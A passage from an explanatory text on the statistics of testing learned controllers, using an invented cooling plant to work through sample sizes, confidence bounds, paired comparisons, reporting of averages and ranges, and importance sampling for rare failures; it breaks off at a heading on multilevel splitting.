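The definition of failure and the controller must also stay fixed. Suppose the team changes the network whenever a test produces a failure, then runs a new test of 299 episodes, but every version still fails in 1% of episodes. New seeds make each test valid on its own, but each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5% for up to ten versions, the team would have to require 528 runs without a failure from each.

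## How many runs does it take to estimate an average or compare two controllers?

The owner of the invented cooling plant also pays for its electricity, so the engineers need to estimate the plant's average electricity use and find out whether a new controller would lower it. The number of runs they need depends on how much the results vary from run to run.

### The square-root law

Suppose that in one of the plant's cases, a day's electricity use averages 200 MWh with a standard deviation of 20 MWh. High and low days partly cancel, so the mean of n runs varies less than a single run. The variances of independent runs add up, which gives the sum of n runs a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n² and leaves s²/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

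standard error of the mean = s/√n

For the plant, the error is 2 MWh after 100 runs, 1 MWh after 400 and 0.2 MWh after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

A confidence interval extends a few standard errors to either side of the mean. The multiplier usually comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for s being an estimate. For 95% confidence it is 2.26 with 10 runs and 1.98 with 100, so 100 runs would give 200 ± 4 MWh.

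The t interval assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed. That usually holds with many runs, but not if a rare event accounts for much of the average. Suppose electricity costs about $20,000 a day, and on one day in 1,000 the controller wrecks a chiller, which costs another $5 million. The true average is $25,000 a day, but a test of 100 one-day runs has about a 90% chance of containing no wrecked chiller. In that case, the engineers would report about $20,000 ± $400.

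### Bounds that need only a known range

Hoeffding's inequality does not require a normal distribution. It requires only independent runs and two limits, a and b, that no result can pass. With 95% confidence, the true mean is then no higher than the observed mean plus

(b − a) · √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n))

The standard deviation does not appear in this formula, so the margin has to be wide enough for the most spread-out results possible, with half of them at a and half at b. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance V. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, describe both methods. The Bernstein margin is

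√(2V · ln(2/0.05)/n) + 7(b − a) · ln(2/0.05)/(3(n − 1))

The second term covers extreme results that the test may have missed, and it shrinks faster than the first as runs accumulate. If the invented plant can use anything from 0 to 500 MWh in a day, the one-sided 95% margins are:

| Runs | t | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 MWh | 48.9 MWh | 61.2 MWh |
| 1,000 | 1.0 MWh | 6.0 MWh | 19.4 MWh |
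| 10,000 | 0.3 MWh | 1.0 MWh | 6.1 MWh |

Hoeffding's bound needs about 34,000 runs to match the t margin at 100.

The bound is useless when the range of possible rewards is very wide. In the CORE-RL tests described earlier, a mean reward of 26.45 had a lower bound of −273.54. Hoeffding's formula gives this gap of about 300 for 10,000 episodes if rewards can span a range of 20,000.

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that calculates such intervals for learned controllers, and one of its examples has the same problem. A controller played 10,000 games of Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of blocks. It scored 25.81 on average, but a game can in principle score anything from 0 to 864. The tool used the DKW method, which requires a known range but also uses the distribution of the observed scores. It gave a 95% interval of 24.84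 to 37.54, whereas a t interval would run from about 25.5 to 26.1.

The DKW interval is lopsided because 10,000 games are too few to rule out that about 1.4% of all games reach the maximum score, which would raise the average by almost 12 points. If the same share scored zero instead, the average would fall by only about one point.

Gros and colleagues consider methods with guaranteed coverage the natural choice for safety-critical uses, but when results have no known limits, their tool provides only the t interval and related methods. Engineers can often avoid this problem by making a claim about a proportion instead of an average. For example, the exact bound for failure rates applies to the claim "at most 1% of days use more than 260 MWh", even if the highest possible daily use is unknown.

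### More cases or more runs per case?

Now suppose a company wants to install the controller in many buildings, and treats each simulated building as a case. Average electricity use differs between buildings with a standard deviation σc of 10 MWh, and between days in the same building with a standard deviation σe of 20 MWh. If the engineers pick C buildings at random and simulate n days in each, the variance of the overall mean is

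σc²/C + σe²/(C·n)

With 1,000 runs in total, the standard error depends heavily on how they divide them:

| Buildings | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 MWh |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 MWh |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 MWh |

With ten buildings, even a million runs would leave the standard error at 3.2 MWh, because the engineers would have almost exact averages for those ten buildings but no new information about any others.

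Treating the 1,000 runs from ten buildings as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 MWh, less than a quarter of the true standard error. It is safer to average the runs within each building and treat the ten averages as the observations, which gives a 95% interval of about ±7.3 MWh.

One run per building would be best if new buildings cost nothing, but somebody has to model each one. If adding a building costs as much as k runs, the most precise design for a fixed budget has

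n = (σe/σc) · √k

runs per building. That is 10 runs if a building costs as much as 25 runs, and 100 if it costs as much as 2,500.

The term for differences between cases disappears if the claim covers only the tested cases. The original plant's ten combinations of weather and load are a complete list for that site. With the same σe, 1,000 runs divided equally among them would estimate their average with a standard error of 0.6 MWh.

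### A guarantee for cases that nobody has tested

A good average over many buildings can hide a few in which the controller performs badly. Schnitzer and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit on the share of new tasks in which a controller's average performance will meet a chosen standard. ("Task" is their word for a case, and two tasks can differ in their physics as well as their goals.)

One method is to sample n tasks, run the controller several times in each, and calculate a lower bound on its average performance in each task. Each bound has a small probability β of being wrong. The next step is to count how many bounds fall below the required standard. A theorem then converts this count into a guarantee for the next task, allowing for the limited number of tasks and the chance that some bounds are wrong.

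For example, suppose the company tests 100 randomly chosen buildings with β set to one in a million, and all 100 lower bounds meet the standard. By the theorem, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the controller meets the standard in at least 92% of new buildings. If it knew the exact average in each of the 100 buildings, the zero-failure formula for failure rates would give 97%. More runs per building can bring more of the lower bounds up to the standard, but raising the figure well beyond 97% requires more buildings.

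Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. In two, a walking or running robot's mass and size changed from task to task. They compared the guarantees, calculated at 99% confidence, with estimates from ten million runs per environment, and the guarantees held in all four.

The guarantee applies only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so a company that samples office buildings gets no guarantee for hospitals. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the step from simulated to physical tasks for future work.

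The guarantee also covers only average performance within a task, so the controller can meet the standard in a building and still have a bad day there. The usual formulas for bounding the chance of a bad day in a new building require independent runs. Runs in the same building are not independent draws from the whole range of buildings and days, so the company could use only one run per building.

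### One trained network says little about the training method

Ten thousand episodes of one network still provide only one sample of the training method that produced it. Suppose the success rates of networks trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even if engineers knew each network's success rate exactly, they could estimate the method's average only to within about 6 points from five training seeds, or 2.3 points from 20. With a single seed they could not calculate an interval, because they would have no information about the spread.

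Gros and colleagues note that influential papers, including the one that introduced the learning algorithm DQN, often judged a method by the training curve of a single run. A training curve plots the average reward of recent training episodes against the amount of training. Those episodes are a poor test because the network is still changing during them, and training algorithms usually add random actions to explore alternatives.

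To measure the difference, Gros and colleagues repeatedly paused training to run test episodes without the random actions. On a simple racing task and a grid world with obstacles, the training curve mostly lay outside the 95% interval of the test results. The two curves also peaked at different times, so the network from the peak of the training curve performed substantially worse than the best one available.

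Gros and colleagues looked for exceptions to this gap and found a few cases in which the training curve was accurate enough, but they describe them as rare. Testing after every training step takes a lot of computation, so the engineers of the cooling plant could save a copy of the network at regular intervals and test only those copies.

Even a proper average over training seeds may not describe the controller that is deployed. Papers usually report the average over seeds, but Gros and colleagues point out that people deploy the best network.

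### Comparing two controllers on separate runs

Two controllers can be much harder to tell apart than to measure. If each runs on its own n episodes, and their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the observed difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

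n = 2.80² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

| Success rates | Runs per controller |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |
| 97% and 98% | about 3,800 |
| 99.7% and 99.8% | about 39,000 |

Raising a controller's success rate from 97% to 98% removes a third of its failures, which may matter a great deal to a plant's owner, but a test with 100 runs per controller would rarely detect the improvement.

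*RoboLab* uses 10 episodes per task and advises at least 100 for conclusions about single tasks or about differences of less than 10 points. With 100 episodes, the 95% interval for one controller's success rate is about ±10 points near 50% and ±6 points near 90%. With 10 episodes, the interval is ±19 points near 90%.

Even 100 episodes per controller is barely enough for a comparison. If two controllers each run 100 separate episodes and succeed in about half of them, the interval for the difference between their success rates is about ±14 points. If one succeeds in 50% of episodes and the other in 60%, the test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. Averages over the whole benchmark are much more precise, since 120 tasks with 10 episodes each give 1,200 episodes per controller.

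### Running both controllers on the same seeds

Much of the variation between episodes comes from the conditions, and two controllers can share those. On a hot day the cooling plant uses more electricity whichever controller is running. If the engineers run both on the same evaluation seeds and subtract the results seed by seed, most of the effect of the weather cancels. The variance of one paired difference is

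σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

where ρ is the correlation between the two controllers' results on the same seed. With standard deviations of 20 MWh and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls from 800 to 80. Detecting a saving of 2 MWh a day with 80% power then takes about 160 shared seeds, compared with 1,570 separate runs per controller.

McNemar's test compares two controllers' successes and failures using only the episodes in which one succeeds and the other fails, because the rest do not show which is better. If the controllers are equally good, each episode in which they differ is equally likely to favour either one. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

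For example, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers for a simulated two-armed robot. The first is the original network. The second combines it with a specialist network, trained on situations in which the original was likely to fail, and a switch that chooses between the two networks based on the starting scene. On the same 1,000 starting scenes, the original network failed 144 times and the combined system failed 133 times. The combined system succeeded in 19 episodes that the original had failed, and failed in 8 that the original had completed.

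p = 2 · Σ C(27, j)/2²⁷, summed over j = 0, 1, …, 8 = 0.052

If the two systems were equally good, the 27 results would behave like fair coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about 5% of tests. The evidence therefore suggests an improvement but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. An unpaired test on the same totals would give a p-value of about 0.48, which is little evidence of any improvement. Pairing helps so much here because the switch left 876 of the 1,000 episodes to the original network.

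The number of shared seeds needed to compare two controllers depends on how often their results differ. For success rates of 97% and 98%, about 1,600 seeds are enough if the results differ in 2% of episodes. If the better controller succeeds in every episode where the other does, the results differ in only 1% of episodes, and about 800 seeds are enough. If their failures are unrelated, sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

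On LIBERO, He and colleagues ran each controller three times from each of 2,000 starting scenes. They calculated intervals by averaging the three results for each scene and resampling whole scenes. The combined system's failure rate was 0.47 points lower than the original network's, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.82.

A more demanding comparison used the same switch with a network trained on randomly collected data. The advantage was 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.67. The LIBERO results therefore support the combined system but do not establish whether the improvement came from choosing the training data by risk, which is the paper's main idea. The intervals also do not include variation between training seeds.

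Pairing works only if the seed produces the same conditions for both controllers. If a controller draws random numbers from the same stream as the weather, one extra draw changes the weather for the rest of the day. The cooling plant's engineers should give the weather, sensor noise and controller separate streams.

The computer can also affect the results. Jiang and colleagues ran the same controller with the same seeds on two machines with the same type of graphics card but different processors. The simulated states diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks they compared, and in five the camera images and the robot's actions also differed. Some episodes ended differently. A tiny rounding difference can grow when the robot touches an object. Repeated runs on one machine were identical, so engineers should run both controllers on the same type of machine.

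### How many record scores are real improvements?

In March 2026, 79 papers reported results on the robot benchmark LIBERO, and new models often set records by small margins. Jiang and colleagues examined whether such gains on several robot benchmarks were statistically significant. Most papers publish only an average score, which is not enough for a paired test.

Suppose an old model fails in 15 of 500 episodes and a new one fails in 10 of the same 500. If the new model's failures are all among the old model's 15, the two differ in five episodes, and the new model does better in all five. A one-sided test for improvement gives a p-value of 0.03. If the failures do not overlap, the new model does better in 15 episodes and worse in 10, and the p-value is 0.21. The published average success rates are 97% and 98% in both cases.

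Jiang and colleagues worked out the range of paired results that could have produced each pair of published scores. They called a gain provably significant only if every possible set of paired results would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Record claims that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

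The other claims may still be true. For many, the averages are not enough to tell, but the results of individual episodes might be. Fewer papers have reported results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so successive records are further apart and easier to confirm. The higher shares for these benchmarks therefore do not necessarily mean that they are better at separating models.

Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with a fixed test set require the result of every episode, so that anyone can run the paired test. If the cooling plant's engineers likewise save each seed's result for the current controller, they won't have to rerun it to compare it with a later version, provided the simulator and hardware stay the same.

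### The best of 20 equal controllers

Choosing the best of many controllers inflates its score, as in the earlier example of 50 networks. Suppose the cooling-plant team saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training. Each has a true success rate of 90%, and the team tests each on its own 100 episodes. The best of the 20 will score about 95.2% on average. If the team compares it with an older controller that has the same true success rate but was tested only once, the new one will typically seem to fail about half as often.

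The error is proportional to the standard error, so running more episodes per checkpoint reduces it. With 10,000 episodes per checkpoint, the winner would score about 90.6%. Adding checkpoints increases the error.

LIBERO has no separate episodes for choosing a checkpoint. To show what this allows, Jiang and colleagues scored several checkpoints on the test episodes and openly reported the best. Their small model averaged 97.6% across four groups of tasks with the best checkpoints and 95.1% with the final ones. Part of this gap may be real, since the final checkpoint is not always the best, but one cannot tell how much from the test episodes. A similar warning comes from He and colleagues about the best rounds of their repeated training.

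The cooling-plant team used 2,000 episodes to choose a checkpoint. Retesting that checkpoint in another 1,000 episodes with new seeds would estimate its success rate to within about 2 points, and the team should report that result instead of the 95.2%.

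## How should averages and ranges across cases be reported?

The upper bound of about 0.77% on the invented cooling plant's failure rate is for all ten cases combined. The hottest case had all three failures in its 100 episodes, so its bound is 7.6%. The other nine cases had no failures in 100 episodes each, so each has a bound of 3.0%. The overall figure is correct, but the test does not show that the failure rate is below 0.77% in any individual case.

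Averages over a benchmark's tasks can also hide large differences between those tasks. On *RoboLab*, the robot model π0.5 succeeds in 28.0% of episodes overall, but in 65.7% of episodes on tasks that involve counting and 10.0% on tasks that depend on knowing how to use an object. Models can also rank differently on one type of task than they do overall. PaliGemma comes last of the five models overall, with 3.4% against 5.0% for π0, but it succeeds twice as often as π0 on the counting tasks.

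### The weights are part of the result

An average across cases depends on how much each case counts:

overall failure rate = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the failure rate in case i and wᵢ is that case's share of days. Benchmarks often set such weights implicitly. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, averages scores over the layouts of each task, then over the tasks in each group, then over the five groups. A task in a small group therefore gets more weight than a task in a large one.

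At a site where the hottest case makes up only 2% of days, the estimated failure rate was 0.06% instead of 0.3%. If the other nine cases share the remaining days equally, the upper bound falls much less. The engineers can bound the two parts separately at 97.5% confidence, so that both bounds hold together in at least 95% of tests:

hottest case, 3 failures in 100: at most 8.5%
other nine cases, 0 failures in 900: at most 0.41%
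whole site: 0.02 × 8.5% + 0.98 × 0.41% = 0.57%

Most of the 0.57% bound comes from the cases where nothing failed. They make up 98% of days, and 900 episodes cannot rule out a small failure rate. To lower the bound, the engineers would mainly have to simulate more ordinary days.

A common formula misses this entirely. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, calculates the standard error of an equally weighted average over T tasks, with n episodes each, as

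(1/T) · √(Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/n)

Like the normal approximation, this approach treats a case without failures as if its failure rate were known to be zero. With the plant's weights, it would give an upper bound of about 0.12%, roughly a fifth of the 0.57%.

The engineers also don't have to run every case equally often. For a given total number of runs, a weighted average is most precise if the number of runs in each case is proportional to the case's weight times its standard deviation. *JustRUA* similarly repeats the tasks whose scores are least reliable. It runs 19 of its 42 tasks once and the other 23 for a total of 92 episodes. The overall score varies less with these 111 episodes than it would if every task ran three times, which would take 126.

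### Three things that people call a range

Suppose the ten cases' average electricity use runs from 150 to 250 MWh a day, with a standard deviation of 20 MWh between days in the same case. A report could then give any of these ranges:

| What the range describes | At the invented plant | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of days within a case | standard deviation of 20 MWh | a more precise estimate of the same spread |
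| Spread of the ten case averages | 150 to 250 MWh | a more precise estimate of the same spread |
| Uncertainty of the overall average | 95% interval of ±1.2 MWh | a narrower interval |

For a case with 100 runs and an average of 200 MWh, a chart might show error bars from 180 to 220 (one standard deviation), 198 to 202 (one standard error) or 196 to 204 (a 95% confidence interval). All three are correct, so the caption has to specify which one the chart shows. It should also state what counts as one observation, because jobs within a run of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, depend on one another, as do the attempts in *PhAIL*.

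Researchers often report a standard error when readers want to know how much results vary. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that standard errors shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows, while the variation does not. They trained controllers with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated tasks, using two learning algorithms, and only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution.

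In one pendulum task, 30% of the training runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. In a simplified version where 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 100, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 46. The band runs from 24 to 116, so it leaves out every failed run and includes scores that no run can reach.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would include those failures. But it would leave out the cooling plant's failures in the hottest case, because they occur on only 3% of days. A safety report needs a separate measure for them.

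### When the highest result becomes a bound

Some reports give the lowest and highest results, but the gap between them widens as the number of runs grows. For a normal distribution, the gap averages 3.1 standard deviations in 10 runs, 5.0 in 100 and 6.5 in 1,000. For the plant's electricity use, that is 62, 100 and 130 MWh, so the same controller would look about twice as erratic after 1,000 runs as after 10.

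The highest result is more useful as a bound on a percentile. The arithmetic is the same as for a test without failures. The highest of n runs reaches the 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is just over 95% for 59 runs, so the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of days get no hotter than the hottest day in the test.

With more runs, evaluators can use a less extreme result as the bound. The second highest of 93 runs, the third highest of 124 and the 39th highest of 1,000 all support the same claim as the highest of 59. These bounds are less pessimistic. On average, 98.3% of days stay below the highest of 59 results, compared with 96.1% for the 39th highest of 1,000.

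Order statistics are results sorted by size. Hanson and Beard note that using them ignores most of the information in the runs. Fitting a distribution to the results uses all of the information, but the answer then depends on choosing the right distribution, which introduces uncertainty that is hard to control.

### Typical days and bad days

In the earlier example of the wrecked chiller, suppose that electricity costs exactly $20,000 every day and that the $5 million accident happens on one day in 1,000. The usual summary measures then give very different figures:

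| Measure | Question it answers | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | What does a day cost in the long run? | $25,000 |
| Median | What does the middle day cost? | $20,000 |
| Interquartile mean: average of the middle half | What does a day cost if we ignore the cheapest and dearest quarters? | $20,000 |
| 99th percentile, a quantile | What cost do 99% of days not exceed? | $20,000 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99% | What do the worst 1% of days cost on average? | $520,000 |

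Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean for comparing training methods, because a few tasks with very high scores can dominate the mean and the median would not change even if nearly half the tasks scored zero. In a study of five algorithms on 26 Atari games, they found that the median needs 50 to 100 training runs before its uncertainty becomes small, and that the interquartile mean had much narrower uncertainty intervals.

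The interquartile mean is a poor choice for an acceptance test because it discards the worst quarter of results, which would usually include every failure of a controller that fails in 3% of episodes. Performance profiles, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, suit such a test better. A profile is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each value, so a reader can find any percentile.

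CVaR needs a careful definition when many runs have the same result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that recommends CVaR for safety-critical tasks, defines it as the average of all losses at or above the chosen percentile. In the chiller example, the 99th percentile is $20,000, which is also the lowest daily cost, so this formula averages all days and gives $25,000. Averaging exactly the worst 1% of days gives $520,000.

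None of these measures can reveal a wrecked chiller that the test has missed.

### Guarantees for robots

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) brought together such bounds on the mean, percentiles, CVaR and failure rate for robot controllers. The percentile bound dates from 1945, and earlier robotics work had used a special case of it, the highest result. Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated robots by recalculating each one 1,000 times from new sets of 100 runs. All the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed, but those for the mean and CVaR were rather loose.

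Like the guaranteed bounds on averages described earlier, those for the mean and CVaR require a known limit, here an upper limit on the cost. The method allows for the possibility that a share

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

of all outcomes lies at that limit, where δ is the permitted risk of error. If ε is larger than the tail in question, the bound is simply the limit itself. At 95% confidence, a bound on the average of the worst 5% of days therefore needs at least 600 runs to be of any use. With 1,000 runs, the assumed limit still has 77% of the weight in the bound, and with 10,000 it has 24%. The upper bound in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) has the same restriction.

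Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, bound the whole distribution, with a margin of about 12 percentage points for 100 runs. In the plant's hottest case, 3% of days exceed the 27 °C limit, so the true share would be at most about 15%. That is twice the exact bound of 7.6%, but it holds at every temperature at once, so the engineers could choose the limit after seeing the results.

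The same study tested a physical robot that pours ice from a red cup. In a changed scene with no other red objects, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which gives a lower bound of 3.5%. The average success rate across the two conditions, 42%, is far from the rate in either.

For success rates, Vincent and colleagues use a bound slightly tighter than the exact one. Their method adds a random number to the count of successes, so two teams with identical results can report different bounds. The exact bound therefore seems preferable for an acceptance test.

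Later work has extended these guarantees. Schnitzer and colleagues cover untested tasks. *Beyond Binary Success*, which shares two authors with the 2024 study, compares controllers using graded scores and lets the evaluator stop early. Its method needed up to 70% fewer evaluations than fixed-size tests. Bourigault (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, uses a pilot to decide which parts of a system need more runs to estimate CVaR accurately. The reported tests of this method used language models that review answers, not physical machines.

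### Making a claim about all ten cases

As with ten repeated tests, the chance that at least one of the plant's ten case bounds is too low can reach 40%. If the engineers want all ten bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, they can calculate each at 99.5% confidence. The bound for the hottest case then rises from 7.6% to 10.5%, and the others rise from 3.0% to 5.2%. They would need 174 failure-free runs in a case to bring its bound back to 3%.

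This is the Bonferroni correction, which GS and colleagues also applied to their noise settings. If the results are independent, the Šidák correction allows an error of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.51%, in each case, which is almost the same as Bonferroni's 0.5%.

A correction is also necessary when choosing the controller with the best bound. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager demonstrated this with 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand. They ran each plan 30 times, randomly varying the egg's density and friction, and picked the plan with the lowest bound on its cost. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound reached its stated confidence of 80%, but the uncorrected one did not. They add that if all candidates share the same seeds, the results are no longer independent and the Bonferroni correction should be used.

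The engineers do not need a correction if they accept the controller only when all ten cases pass. If the controller fails too often in one case, it can be accepted only when that case's bound is too low, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other cases there are. This rule disadvantages the producer, because a good controller can be rejected on any of the ten cases.

### Is the worst case really the worst?

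If all ten cases had a true failure rate of 3%, the case with the most failures would still average 5.8 in 100 runs, and the case with the fewest would average 0.7. A reader could easily mistake this gap for a real difference between cases.

There is better evidence that the plant's hottest case is riskier than the others. All three failures occurred in it, and if all ten cases were equally risky, three failures would fall in the same case only 1% of the time. The test cannot rank the other nine by risk because none had a failure.

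Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found similar instability in language models. On one of three benchmarks, the group with the lowest accuracy remained the lowest in fewer than half of the resampled tests. On another, which covers six languages, a new prompt improved accuracy on the worst language, Amharic, by 6.1 points. German became the worst, so the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points. They recommend reporting both figures.

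After retraining, the cooling-plant engineers could likewise report the new worst case alongside the result for the original worst case. They should use new seeds for both, because a case that looked worst partly by chance will tend to improve even if the controller hasn't changed.

### A model results table

For the invented plant, with a limit of 27 °C and the hottest case on 2% of days, the report could look like this:

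| | Whole site | Hottest case | Each of the other nine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 100% | 2% | 10.9% |
| Runs, each lasting one day | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Failures (above 27 °C at any step) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Estimated failure rate per day | 0.06% | 3% | 0% |
| 95% upper bound, taken alone | 0.57% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| 95% upper bounds for all ten cases together | – | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Average daily electricity use, with 95% interval | 196 ± 1.3 MWh | 250 ± 4 MWh | 150 to 240 MWh, each ± 4 |
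| Peak temperature that 95% of days do not exceed, at 95% confidence | – | 27.3 °C | 24.0 to 26.1 °C |
| Average peak on the hottest 5% of days, estimate only | – | 27.2 °C | 23.9 to 26.0 °C |
| Highest temperature in any run | 27.8 °C | 27.8 °C | 26.3 °C |

The 27.3 °C is the second-highest daily peak in the hottest case's 100 runs, and the 27.2 °C is the average of the five highest. The average has no bound because 100 runs are too few to calculate one. The table should also give the seed of the worst episode.

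Because the chillers' capacity loss is fixed but unknown, the engineers should print a separate table for each value they tested.

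## How can failures too rare for ordinary sampling be found and counted?

In the invented cooling plant, 3 of 1,000 episodes exceeded the temperature limit, which was enough for a rough estimate. Some failures are much rarer and worse. Suppose that on one day in 100,000 the controller overcools the water until a pipe freezes and bursts. The chance that 1,000 one-day episodes include even one burst pipe is about 1%.

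With a true failure rate of p, the share of failures in n independent runs has a relative error (its standard error divided by p) of

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

If one run in 100,000 fails, estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 10 million runs. If each run simulates one day and takes one second, that is 116 days on one processor. Even ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

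### Searching for a failure

Engineers who only want to know whether the pipe can burst may need far fewer runs. They can use falsification, which searches for any sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual steps. Engineers first choose a measure of how close an episode came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft or, at the plant, the lowest water temperature. An algorithm then changes the disturbances to bring the episode closer to failure. The algorithm can be a general optimiser, a path planner that builds the sequence step by step, or a second learned controller rewarded when the first one fails.

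In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained such an attacker to steer the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated automated car. In one resulting crash, a vehicle cut in front of the car while two others closed in from behind and boxed it in.

Such examples help engineers repair a controller, but they don't give a failure rate. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a model that generates sensor noise intended to make a driving system crash. In one scenario, up to 21.34% of the generated samples caused a crash. That figure measures how effective the generated noise is at causing crashes. Under ordinary sensor noise, a collision in that scenario was extremely unlikely.

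### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to know how likely each sampled condition is, both in the test and in operation. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

Suppose the pipe bursts only when a temperature sensor fails. The sensor fails on one day in 1,000, and the pipe bursts on one in 100 of those days. The engineers choose a new test distribution, called the proposal, in which the sensor fails on half of all days. They run 10,000 episodes and give each one a weight:

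weight = true probability / probability in the test
day with a failed sensor: 0.001/0.5 = 0.002
ordinary day: 0.999/0.5 = 1.998

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the number of all episodes. About 50 episodes will end with a burst pipe, so the result is about

50 × 0.002/10,000 = 1 in 100,000

The relative error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need 5 million runs to match it.

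The correction works because the two changes cancel. If P(x) is the true probability of condition x and q(x) its probability in the test, then

Σ q(x) · (P(x)/q(x)) · F(x) = Σ P(x) · F(x) = p

The only requirement is that q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Disturbances that change at every step make this harder, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. A ratio of 1.05 at each of the plant's 288 steps gives a weight of more than a million. A few episodes with huge weights can dominate the estimate.

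### How a small error can hide a missed failure

Now suppose the pipe can also burst because a valve sticks, which happens on 2 in 100,000 ordinary days. The engineers don't know about the valve and run the same test, which contains about 5,000 ordinary days. There is a 90% chance that the valve never sticks on those days. If it doesn't, the engineers report a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 14%, when the true rate is 3 in 100,000.

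In most of the other tests, the valve sticks once. That episode has a weight of 1.998 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000. The method is correct on average, but almost every test gives a badly wrong estimate.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can underestimate a failure rate without any warning in the data. Suppose a system fails if a normally distributed disturbance is more than 5 standard deviations above its mean or more than 4 below. The true failure rate is about 3.2 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the lower side. If engineers centre the proposal distribution on the upper limit, the runs will almost never reach the lower one. The estimate will settle at about 1/110 of the true rate, and the error calculated from the runs can still look reasonable.

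A simulated pendulum shows the same problem. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, estimated how often random pushes tip it more than 45° to either side. The true rate, from 10 million plain runs, was 1.96 in 100,000. They then gave each method ten trials of 50,000 runs:

| Method | Average relative error | Spread between trials |
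|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −39% | 99 points |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% | 5 points |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | −4% | 6 points |

The cross-entropy method adjusts its proposal towards failures it has already found. Here it found only the pendulum's falls to one side, so it missed about half of all failures, and its ten trials gave nearly the same wrong answer. The newer method lets the proposal depend on the pendulum's current state, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning.

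A common safeguard is to mix some of the original distribution into the proposal. If 10% of the draws come from the original, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much a single surprising run can distort the estimate, but tests can still miss failures. Half of the plant's episodes were ordinary days, and most tests still missed the valve. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses several proposals that repel one another, so that they don't all concentrate on the same kind of failure.

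### Multilevel splitting

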